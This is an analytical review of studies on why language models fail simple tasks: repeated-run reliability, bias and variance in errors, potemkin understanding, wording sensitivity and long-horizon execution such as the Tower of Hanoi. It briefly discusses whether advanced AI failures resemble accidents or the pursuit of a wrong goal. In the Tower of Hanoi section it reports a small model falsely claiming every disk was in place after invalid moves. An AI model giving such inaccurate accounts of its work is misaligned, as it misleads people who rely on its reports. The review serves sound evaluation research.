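*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of this kind, used questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of its 136 question families has an original and three variants that change things like names or layout but need the same skill. The researchers ran each of the 544 questions six times on 18 models.

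Six runs are enough to calculate pass@4 and pass^4 by considering every way of choosing four of them. If a model gets five of the six right, any four runs include a success, so pass@4 is 1. Only 5 of the 15 choices leave out the failure, so pass^4 is one-third.

The top five models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single attempts. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a 92.4 percent chance of getting all four questions in a family right four times each, while the weakest of the 18 models had an 18.6 percent chance. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

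GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining errors were nearly all consistent. It failed 2.2 percent of single attempts, and it failed all four attempts on 2.1 percent of the questions. When Kelly and colleagues reduced its reasoning effort, it failed 5.1 percent of single attempts, but still failed all four on only 2.1 percent of the questions. Less reasoning seems to have caused more intermittent errors without increasing the number of questions the model couldn't answer at all.

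Kelly and colleagues conclude that lack of ability is rarely why leading models fail these tasks, partly because the top twelve models almost always succeeded at least once in each family. This is weak evidence, because a model needs only one success in sixteen attempts at four different questions, and it could easily get that while always failing one of the four.

Their better evidence is that failing one question only slightly raised a model's chance of failing the others in the family, whereas a model that couldn't count should have trouble with all four counting questions. If failures on different questions were unrelated, Gemini 4 Carbon would have got all sixteen attempts right in 77.4 percent of families. It did so in 80.5 percent.

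A narrow partial rule could still cause failures like these. The double-nines model would fail one sum and get three similar ones right if the first were the only one with two consecutive columns that add to 9. A variant tests for a partial rule only if it keeps the feature that triggers the failure. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and that variant accounted for 78 of the 89 failures. Something about it causes the errors, and the next step would be to write more variants that share that feature.

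Consistent failure can come from an auxiliary demand, such as visual perception, as well as from a missing rule. An AI judge attributed 73 percent of the wrong answers to visual perception, and a second judge agreed about the cause in 84 percent of cases. A model that can't make out overlapping keys on a ring may miscount them every time, even though it counts well.

Some of the smaller models' errors in simple text procedures look much more like slips. In 42 of 132 such cases, the model worked out the correct result and then wrote a different final answer.

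The questions don't fairly represent everyday ones, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model had already answered wrong. Individuals got 90.8 percent of the original questions right on their single attempt, and a reviewer attributed every miss to human error rather than a badly written question. Nobody asked them the same questions again, so we don't know how many of their errors were slips.

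*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who got a question wrong saw it again later and had to explain their choice. In one question, Ali is facing Chicago and then turns right, and people had to say where Chicago is in relation to Ali. Their first and second answers agreed moderately, and more for some types of question than for others, so neither random slips nor fixed misunderstandings seem to explain all of their errors.

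### Failures that depend on a single number

Rare errors can be highly consistent too. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on simple word problems, using about 100,000 versions of each with different names and numbers. In a problem about juggling, about 82 percent of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. With 168 balls, it correctly calculated that half is 84, but then said that two-sevenths of 84 is 12 instead of 24.

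On a problem about making coffee, another model failed mostly when the recipe used exactly one cup of water. It would start converting cups into teaspoons, which the problem didn't call for. Someone who tried a few hundred random versions of either problem might never notice the pattern.

Kim and colleagues also took a majority vote over several runs of the same problem. Voting removes occasional errors, and the failures that remained were even more concentrated on a few numbers. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes a voting system that assumes errors in separate runs are independent, but a vote can't correct the answer to a problem that the model gets wrong every time.

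Kim and colleagues find rare failures in fewer runs by starting with random problems and noting which names and numbers appear in the failures. They then use those names and numbers more often and repeat. They give the oversampled problems less weight when calculating the overall failure rate. In the best case, random sampling needed 156 times as many runs for an equally precise estimate.

Their search adjusts each number separately, so it would probably miss the double-nines rule if it varied the digits of a sum. Two digits that add to 9 could be 0 and 9, 1 and 8, and so on, so no single digit is unusually common. An evaluator would have to vary the column totals instead, and would probably do that only after suspecting a problem with carrying.

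### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide error into bias, which is how far the average answer is from the truth, and variance, which is how much the answers differ from one another. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this to repeated runs of the same model, usually at least 30 for each question:

error = bias² + variance

They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". One of their error measures is the Brier score. For a four-option question, each answer becomes a list of four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. The error is the squared distance from the correct list, which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one.

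A model that picks the right option 90 percent of the time and the same wrong option otherwise has an average error of 0.2. Its average list has 0.9 for the right option and 0.1 for the wrong one, so the bias² is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The remaining 0.18, or 90 percent of the error, is variance. A model that always picks the same wrong option has no variance.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as inconsistent as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers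 and left the bias unchanged.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the researchers blur their technical sense of "incoherence" with the everyday one. A second critique, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that their experiments don't settle the conclusion, because the main one only groups questions by how long models reasoned about them, and those questions may differ in other ways. The researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and found more variance in the longer ones. But a model might reason for longer on the attempts where it is already unsure.

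The main weakness of using variance to tell slips from missing rules is that a model's answers can change from run to run either because it slips or because it is guessing. A model that knows nothing and picks one of four options at random has an average error of 1.5, half from bias and half from variance. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* likewise argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

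### Hard questions make slips cluster

Consistent errors can also be misleading. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions that mortgage officers ask about bank statements and loan applications. They wrote two versions of the documents for each question and answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 10.7 times as likely to get one version wrong when it got the other wrong as when it got the other right. For the other models, this ratio ranged from 3.0 to 6.8. If errors were independent, it would be 1. *MortarBench* concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors came from false beliefs.

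Random slips can produce ratios like these if some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model slips on half its attempts at the hardest 20 percent of questions and on 2 percent of its attempts at the rest. If it gets the first version of a question wrong, the question is probably hard, and the chance of getting the second version wrong is 43 percent. If it gets the first version right, that chance is about 7 percent. The ratio is 5.8, even though the model has no false beliefs and every slip is independent.

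Bock and Miller's students would show the same pattern if they took the test twice, because most of their errors came after openings like "the key to the cabinets". Corder's advice to look for systematic errors has the same limitation.

Toles and colleagues could have better distinguished false beliefs from slips by running each set of documents many times. A model with a firm false belief should be wrong nearly every time and usually in the same way, while a model that slips on hard questions should often be right. They have more direct evidence for some of the errors, because they read Gemini's reasoning in 36 of its wrong answers. They attributed eight to a lack of knowledge about the industry, including a false assumption that all wire transfers are international. A model following that rule would get many domestic transfers wrong.

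A fixed slip rate is a simplification even for a single rule. In their work on tutoring software, Anderson, Corbett and colleagues assumed that knowledge grows stronger with practice and that people make slips when they apply weak knowledge. On this view, knowing a rule is a matter of degree, and a student who has learned one can still slip often.

### When more data doesn't help

Sometimes different slip and guess rates fit the answers equally well, which means the rates are not identifiable. Gu and Xu proved that DINA avoids this problem exactly when the questions meet three conditions. Each skill must have at least one question that requires only that skill. Each skill must also be required by at least three questions in total. Finally, if you set aside one single-skill question for each skill, no two skills may be required by exactly the same remaining questions.

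Gu and Xu give an example with two skills and ten questions. Each skill has one question that tests it alone, and the other eight questions require both. They simulated 100,000 students and correctly estimated that the guess rates on the two single-skill questions were both about 20 percent. But rates of 32 percent and 5 percent, with slightly different numbers of students having each skill, fit the data exactly as well. Simulating more students would not have shown which rates were right, but adding questions that require one skill without the other would.

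An evaluator of language models could easily make the same mistake. If almost every question about carrying also requires the model to read numbers from a photographed receipt, the evaluator may not be able to tell whether wrong answers come from the carrying or the reading.

Averaging can also hide the difference between knowledge and guessing. In Bayesian knowledge tracing, the average score at each step depends on the guess rate and the share of students who knew the rule at the start only through the product

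(1 − s − g) × (1 − share who knew the rule).

If students who know the rule still answer wrongly 5 percent of the time, a class where 36 percent know it and the rest guess correctly 30 percent of the time has the same average scores as a class where 51 percent know it and the rest guess correctly 10 percent of the time.

A teacher can use individual records to tell the two classes apart. If the chance of learning at each step is 10 percent, about 40 percent of students in the first class would get their first two answers right, and about 47 percent in the second. Van de Sande shows that the problem disappears when the tutor uses each student's sequence of answers, as long as the sequence includes both right and wrong answers. *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2017) also argues that this was never a true identifiability problem.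 Evaluators should likewise publish results for each question and each run, because an average accuracy of 90 percent fits all three models in the table above.

### Applying a wrong rule at random

One successful rerun rules out a partial rule only if that rule gives the same answer every time. The one-column lookahead that Baeumel and colleagues found can leave two possible digits, and a model that picks between them at random will get the same sum right on half of its attempts. Assuming a slip rate of 5 percent, a success on the rerun then favours the full rule over the partial one by only 1.9 to 1, while a second failure favours the partial rule by 10 to 1.

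An evaluator can look for a missing rule by testing the model on many sums of the suspected kind. Suppose a model gets about half of its sums right when the middle digits add to 9, and nearly all of the others. Guessing between two digits would also be right about half the time, which suggests that the model has no working rule for these sums. The failures would look like slips if the evaluator examined them one by one, because no single sum fails every time.

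A score between chance and perfection is harder to interpret. After "the key to the cabinets", Bock and Miller's students seem to have chosen the right verb about three-quarters of the time, when guessing would have given half. This could happen if everyone knew the rule but slipped a quarter of the time, or if half the students always got it right and the other half guessed. With repeated trials, everyone in the first group would score around 75 percent, while the second group would split into people near 100 and people near 50. But a single model that switched at random between the rule and guessing would score about 75 percent on every such sentence, and so would a model that always used the rule but slipped a quarter of the time.

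## Can a model state a rule or pass a test without having the rule?

Correct answers can mislead an evaluator as much as wrong ones. Jiang and Zhai trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on puzzles about people standing in a line. It then got at least 99 percent of new puzzles right, even with 2,048 people in the line. But the program that wrote the puzzles began each one with a list of everyone's names in the order they were standing, and the model had mostly learned to read the answer off that list. When the researchers shuffled the names, accuracy fell to 62 percent with one wording and 66 percent with another, on questions where guessing gives 50 percent. That was only a few points better than before the training.

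An evaluator who writes the puzzles can look for shortcuts like this one. A model's passing exam score or clear explanation of a rule is harder to interpret, because we normally accept either as evidence that a person understands.

### Why a few exam questions are enough for people

An exam covers a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work anyway because people misunderstand things in only a few, predictable ways. A haiku, for example, has three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Someone who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way, and a teacher can find the mistake with one question.

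To state the argument formally, they define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every possible example or definition as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*, and H is the set of interpretations that people actually have. A small set of questions S is a "keystone" if nobody with a wrong interpretation could answer all of it correctly:

if f is in H, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

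This guarantee covers only the interpretations in H. A language model could have an interpretation that no person has, answer every keystone question correctly, and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake fronts known as Potemkin villages. Random sums are a good test for schoolchildren because children don't drop carries only at double nines, but the double-nines model would score about 97 percent on them.

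Some evidence suggests that human misunderstandings are as orderly as the argument requires. If all architects are bakers and all chemists are bakers, nothing follows about whether any architects are chemists. *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning* (Bombach, Lakshmanan and Ragni, 2026) describes a meta-analysis in which 31 percent of people answered correctly that nothing follows, while 47 percent concluded that all architects are chemists. All the other wrong answers together made up only 22 percent.

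### Good definitions, bad poems

In an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. GPT-4o explained this correctly to Mancoridis and colleagues, but when they asked it to write in the scheme, it used words that didn't rhyme. When they then asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly said no.

To find out how common this is, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 percent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40 percent of the time at writing an example, and 40 percent of the time at editing one so that it did or didn't fit the concept. Models were wrong about 27 percent of the time when judging whether an example fit. The reported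 failure rate for that task is 0.55 because it is doubled so that guessing would score 1.

Mancoridis and colleagues' second procedure needs no human graders. It starts with exam questions from MMLU, a standard collection. Whenever a model answers one correctly, it writes five related questions and answers them, then writes a slightly wrong version of each answer. The same model grades both versions in separate prompts. Its grades were wrong about 31 percent of the time, a rate the researchers again double, to 0.62.

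The paper calls this a lower bound on potemkin understanding. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong, and the model also misses some mistakes by approving wrong answers. This reasonably supports a lower bound on how often something goes wrong, though the bound should then be 31 percent. It isn't a lower bound on how often models lack the concept, because a slip in answering or grading can also make a model reject its own answer.

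### Did the models lack the concepts?

Some of the writing tasks had difficult requirements beyond the concept being tested. A model might have to write an example about friendship that included dialogue and the word "gravity", or construct a game theory payoff table in which every number was different. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory writing task, while no model failed more than 27 percent of those in psychology. As in the dispute over shuffled alphabets, a model could understand the idea and still make a mistake in meeting the other requirements.

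Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but they didn't give the tasks to any people. For psychology, the models had to spot biases in Reddit posts, and the correct answer was the majority answer from three psychologists. Someone who knows what catastrophising is might disagree with them about a particular post. A person can also define iambic pentameter without being able to write a decent sonnet.

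People also have many rules they can't state, such as the one for pronouncing the plural ending in "taps" and "tabs". A correct definition is therefore neither necessary for having a rule nor enough to prove that someone has it.

For most concepts, each model wrote only one example, so we don't know whether it would have succeeded on a second try. Mancoridis and colleagues tried a longer test that required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept. This only slightly improved their predictions of whether the model would get ten further questions right. But a model that has the concept and slips on 5 percent of questions will get all ten right only about 60 percent of the time.

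Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models' ideas were wrong but consistent. Someone who believes that haikus have a 5-8-5 syllable pattern will write one that way and later accept it as a haiku. The researchers asked nine models to write examples and non-examples of each concept, and later asked each model whether each one it had written was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time and o3-mini less than 2 percent. The researchers conclude that models can have conflicting ideas of the same concept.

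When people notice their own mistake, that is one of the better signs that it was a slip, and GPT-4o recognised that its own poem didn't rhyme. A high rate of self-contradiction could therefore come from slips in writing as easily as from a muddled concept.

If a model fails often but rarely contradicts itself, its failures are less likely to be execution errors. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself only 2 percent of the time but failed about half of the editing tasks. It may have consistently misunderstood some concepts, or the editing may have been hard for other reasons. Having it repeat the same edits several times would help show which explanation is right.

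Models might define a haiku correctly just because so many texts contain the definition. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, avoided this problem by describing invented languages with unusual rules and giving no examples. Every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. So models can sometimes apply a rule they know only from a description. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that when models fail, it may be partly because they have difficulty controlling which patterns their text follows, rather than because they don't know the rule.

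### The same puzzle in two wordings

Jiang and Zhai test whether a model can apply a rule, without asking it to state one. Each puzzle is about the two people at the ends of a line of 4 to 1,024 people, with the clues given in random order. A second version replaces some clues like "Amy is in front of Bob" with equivalents like "Bob is behind Amy" and shuffles the clues again. The rule and the correct answer stay the same.

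They sort the pairs into three shares. R is the share in which the model gets both versions right, D the share in which it gets both wrong, and U the share in which it gets exactly one right:

R + D + U = 1

average accuracy = R + U/2

With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 had an R of 56.8 percent, a U of 32.7 percent and a D of 10.5 percent, for an average accuracy of about 73 percent. At that accuracy, R would be about 53 percent if success on one version were independent of success on the other, and about 60 percent if GPT-4.1 knew the answer to some puzzles in both wordings and guessed the rest. The actual R falls between the two, so getting a puzzle right in one wording was only weak evidence that GPT-4.1 would get it right in the other.

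Average accuracy can hide how often rewording a question changes whether a model gets it right. GPT-5-mini got exactly one version right in 32.9 percent of pairs, but the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out, so its accuracy across all sizes was 70 percent on the original wording and 72 percent on the other.

Agreement between the two versions can be just as misleading, since a model that always answers yes gets perfect agreement. When Jiang and Zhai switched off four small components of another model, Qwen3-8B, its agreement rose from 81 to 93 percent while its accuracy fell.

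Replacing "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" lowered GPT-4.1's average accuracy across all sizes from 93.1 to 70.9 percent, while Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 81.4 to 86.2 percent. GPT-4.1 answered yes to 78 percent of the left/right puzzles, although yes was correct for only half. Those figures imply that it got about 99 percent of the "yes" puzzles right but wrongly answered yes to 57 percent of the others. Much of GPT-4.1's failure may be a bias towards one answer, as in the argument over grammaticality judgements.

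Models had more trouble with invented direction words. Jiang and Zhai told them in the prompt that "vorpward" and "morpward" were opposites, but every model they tested still gave consistent answers across the two wordings only about as often as chance would predict.

A longer line doesn't require more reasoning, because the model can use a shortcut. If the question is about Amy, who is at one end, one sentence saying she is in front of somebody shows that she is at the front. The model only has to find that sentence among 1,023, so adding people mostly increases the number of sentences it has to search.

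More reasoning raised the agreement between GPT-5.4's answers to the two versions from 79.2 percent with reasoning off to 98.4 percent at medium effort, where nearly all the answers were correct. With 2,048 people in the line, though, even at high effort its accuracy was 94 percent on the original version and only 65 percent on the reworded one. The puzzles of that size also mixed the two phrasings differently, so the length of the line may not be the only reason for the gap.

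These results can't show whether a model failed because it misread "behind", missed the relevant sentence or drew the wrong conclusion from it.

### How much should a change of wording matter?

Jiang and Zhai's strict standard for competence allows no mistakes, so people who know the rule would also fail it. Someone who gets 1 percent of answers wrong has about a 2 percent chance of completing 200 pairs without a mistake. People missed about 9 percent of Kelly and colleagues' easy questions, even after the researchers had removed every question that more than one in four people missed.

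People also answer the same problem differently on different occasions. Bombach and colleagues analysed an experiment in which 100 people solved the same 64 logic problems twice, a week apart, without being told whether they were right. Many did better the second time, but each person's overall pattern of answers stayed fairly stable, so a changed answer doesn't necessarily mean that the person is reasoning differently.

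A fairer condition would require the model to get each puzzle right on a clear majority of attempts in every wording. It would also require that rewording a puzzle change the model's answer no more often than repeating the same wording does. The first requirement allows for slips, and the second tests for sensitivity to wording that slips alone wouldn't explain.

Jiang and Zhai collected some of the data needed for the second part by sending the original puzzles twice. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer 96.4 percent of the time, compared with 87.9 percent when the wording changed. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 75.1 and 67.1 percent. Rewording therefore lowered both models' consistency by about 8 points, but GPT-5-mini gave different answers to about a quarter of the puzzles even when the wording stayed the same.

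With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 would fail the second part of the condition, because its answers matched 90.3 percent of the time on identical puzzles but 79.2 percent of the time on reworded ones. At medium reasoning effort, it would come very close to passing, with rates of 98.8 and 98.4 percent.

The word "behind" caused most of GPT-4.1's trouble. Shuffling the sentences left its accuracy almost unchanged, but rewriting all of them with "behind" lowered it from 93.1 to 84.1 percent. The model may have a partial rule that works less well for one of the two phrases, or the rewritten puzzles may cause more slips. Jiang and Zhai sent only the originally worded puzzles twice. Sending the rewritten ones several times would show whether the model keeps failing the same puzzles.

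The model that read the order off the list of names would have passed even the strict condition. It got nearly every puzzle right in both wordings because both versions listed the names in the same order. Rewording can expose a shortcut only if it changes the feature the shortcut relies on.

### Working out the best choice and making another

A model can also work out correctly what to do and then do something else. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied this with a game in which each button pays out a different random amount, and the player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible. A well-known strategy called UCB gives every button a score and presses the one with the highest. In its textbook form, the score is

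average payout so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of presses and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second term favours buttons that the player has rarely tried. A button with no presses has an infinite score, so the strategy tries them all at least once.

The researchers told Google's Gemma 2 27B to write out the strategy, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button 87 percent of the time. But even when its calculation was correct, it chose the button with the highest score only 21 percent of the time, and the best button it had already tried 58 percent of the time.

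Those two choices differ only when the model hasn't yet tried the highest-scoring button. The failures therefore occurred mostly in that situation, which makes them look more like a competing habit of sticking with what has worked than like random slips. When the researchers had the model try every button at the start, it did nearly as well as UCB.

*PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test with three buttons and smaller models. After reasoning correctly, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right button 41.6 percent of the time, and a version trained to read scientific papers did so 50.3 percent of the time. But the original model reasoned correctly on only 13.7 percent of steps, so it mostly went wrong in its reasoning, before choosing a button.

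In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, a newer and much larger study, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested models that choose an action from a list without writing out their reasoning. They asked each model what to do next and, separately, asked factual questions about the same situation, such as whether its last action had worked. The six most accurate models answered every factual question correctly in 73 to 85 percent of the cases where they chose a wrong action.

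These systems answered all the factual questions correctly in most situations, so most of their errors would fall in those situations even without a large gap between knowing and doing. Misreading a situation still made errors more likely. One system, JEV, chose wrongly in 21 percent of situations when it had the facts right and in 38 percent when it didn't. The factual questions also didn't always cover everything a system needed to know.

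Li and colleagues built 1,200 situations in which the facts they asked the model about were enough to determine the right action. Each came with four numbered rules, and the model had to apply the first one whose condition was true. JEV answered nearly all the factual questions correctly, and it always chose the right action when given a plain list of the facts. When given the full record of events, it chose the right action only 79.1 percent of the time. In about half of its errors, it skipped a rule that applied and used a later one that also applied.

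When the researchers added JEV's own earlier answers to the prompt, its accuracy rose to 96.8 percent. Those answers contained no information beyond what was already in the record, so this is strong evidence that JEV had both the facts and the rule but often failed to use them together. Not every model had this difficulty. Gemma-4-31B was right 99.1 percent of the time when given the full record. GPT-6.1, which reasons before it answers, was right 92.8 percent of the time, and in most of its errors it had also misread a fact.

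*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) also finds that, in simple grid worlds described in text, some failures occur when models turn information into action. It notes that its measurements can't identify the cause of each failure. When the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another decision, its action followed the new reasoning, so the written reasoning did affect the action, at least in this setting.

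Li and colleagues found that reminding models of the facts helped much less outside their specially built situations. In simulated household tasks, the reminders raised JEV's accuracy by about 5 points, while giving it the next step in the plan, such as fetching an object or heating it, raised accuracy by 16. JEV could name that step correctly only two-thirds of the time. Many of the wrong actions it took after reading the facts correctly therefore probably happened because it couldn't identify the next step, rather than because it failed to act on a step it had identified.

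## Can a model know a procedure and still fail to carry it out?

In Li and colleagues' tests, JEV chose the wrong action about a fifth of the time, even though it had the facts and the rules and needed to choose only one action. In a procedure with hundreds of steps, a model has hundreds of chances to make this kind of error.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) started a long argument about such failures with *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on puzzles that get longer while the rules stay the same. The best known of these is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, starts on the first of three pegs. The player has to move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution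 for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

The models solved the small puzzles, but most scored close to zero by nine disks. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution method in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it, but the models still failed at about the same number of disks. The researchers concluded that reasoning models are limited in following logical steps as well as in finding them.

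The same result suggests that the models' trouble was probably in carrying out the method. If they had lacked the method, reading it in the prompt should have helped. They may have already known the method for the Tower of Hanoi, a standard programming exercise, but the result was similar on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle.

### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the test could not distinguish a model that fails from one that runs out of space. Each move takes about 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about 12 disks. Some models also stopped partway and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though there were only a few trials.

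Lack of space can't explain most of the failures. Lawsen accepts that most models failed well before the limit, and suggests that they stopped early because they misjudged how much room they had. But a model that stops early should leave a list of correct moves. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 with eight disks, and within the first 100 moves with ten. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempting the seven-disk puzzle, which takes 127 moves. Its first 22 moves were correct, the 23rd was illegal, and the next 40 were also invalid. After move 63, its output stated that every disk was in place.

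Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the effect of answer length. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still had trouble at around eight disks.

Lawsen's programs are better evidence that the models know the method. But programs for this puzzle are widely available online, so a model could reproduce one from memory, just as it can recite the definition of a haiku.

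In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. Lawsen correctly pointed out that no solution exists for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three, and that the original experiments had marked models wrong for not finding one. Shojaee and colleagues later removed those cases, but noted that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and three pairs need only 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could take 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work. River Crossing therefore seems to test finding a solution more than carrying out a long one.

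In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a small error rate per move can produce what looks like a collapse. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 percent of the eight-disk puzzles. A model with an independent 99.3 percent chance of getting each move right would do about as well. With the same knowledge of the procedure, it would solve 43 percent of seven-disk puzzles, 3 percent of nine-disk puzzles and 0.1 percent of ten-disk puzzles.

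A constant slip rate doesn't fit all the results, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten. With a constant slip rate, the first error would come at about the same move in both cases. DeepSeek-R1 also failed at eight disks with its temperature set to zero, which Shojaee and colleagues take as evidence that sampling was not the main cause. A temperature of zero rules out errors from random sampling, but the network can still rank a wrong move highest.

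### A task with nothing to plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that people had mistaken execution failures on the puzzles for reasoning failures. They define planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying those steps out. To study execution alone, they designed a task that requires no planning and no knowledge from training.

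The model receives a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the model should answer 88, then 57, then −7.

Sinha and colleagues gave this task to seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, without letting them write out their working. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

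The models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. When they had to add each new number to their own running total, accuracy slowly fell, and it fell faster when they also had to look the number up. The weak point seems to be keeping track of the total while doing something else. Some errors were more trivial, such as when Qwen3-8B wrote a whole sum ("39 + 51 = 90") where only the total belonged and was marked wrong.

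### From one step to a thousand

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing H steps without an error is p^H. To find the length of task that it completes with probability s, set

p^H = s

and take logarithms of both sides, which gives H ln(p) = ln(s), or

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

Sinha and colleagues call H the horizon length. A tenfold reduction in errors makes it about ten times as long:

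| Accuracy per step (p) | Steps with a 50 percent chance of no error | Steps with a 99 percent chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 100 |

Sinha and colleagues take an optimistic view of this because an improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent accuracy, which looks tiny on a test of single steps, lets a model complete tasks ten times as long. The last column is less encouraging, because someone who needs a task to succeed 99 times in 100 can trust a model with 99.9 percent accuracy for only about ten steps.

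Qwen3-32B would have had an even chance of reaching turn 69 with a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn. It did much worse because its accuracy fell as the task went on.

### Errors that breed errors

The decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share of the totals were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

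With an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length alone reduced accuracy. The more errors the researchers planted in the history, the further accuracy fell. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect on turn 100 after an error-free history, but planted errors lowered their accuracy too. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

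Planted errors had no such effect on Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded them for correct answers, or because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the conversation. Prompting ordinary models to think step by step did not remove the effect, but showing them only the most recent turns reduced it.

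Counting errors can be a misleading way to decide whether a model has a rule. The DINA model and similar methods assume that slips are independent, but within one conversation they may not be. Ten wrong totals that follow a single slip in the same conversation are much weaker evidence of a missing rule than ten wrong totals in separate conversations. An evaluator can test whether the first error affected the later answers by replacing it with the right answer and seeing whether they improve.

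### What later models can do

When Sinha and colleagues let models reason and gave them all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy, which is equivalent to about one wrong step in 10,000. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 numbers and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. These were leading models in 2025, and the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports solving the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A separate call to a model produced each move. The system discarded replies that showed signs of trouble and took votes on the rest until one move was far enough ahead. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model working through MD5, a procedure that turns a file into a short digital fingerprint, in 196 tool calls, each dependent on earlier ones.

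Without such help, models still do worse as procedures or conversations get longer. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) gave models arithmetic procedures to follow, and their average accuracy was about 43 percentage points lower on 95-step procedures than on 5-step ones. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had Qwen3 models keep a counter, writing it down and reading it back at every step. Extra blocks of text in the conversation impaired the models' ability to keep the counter far more than their processing of each item.

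### Steps that a model nearly always gets wrong

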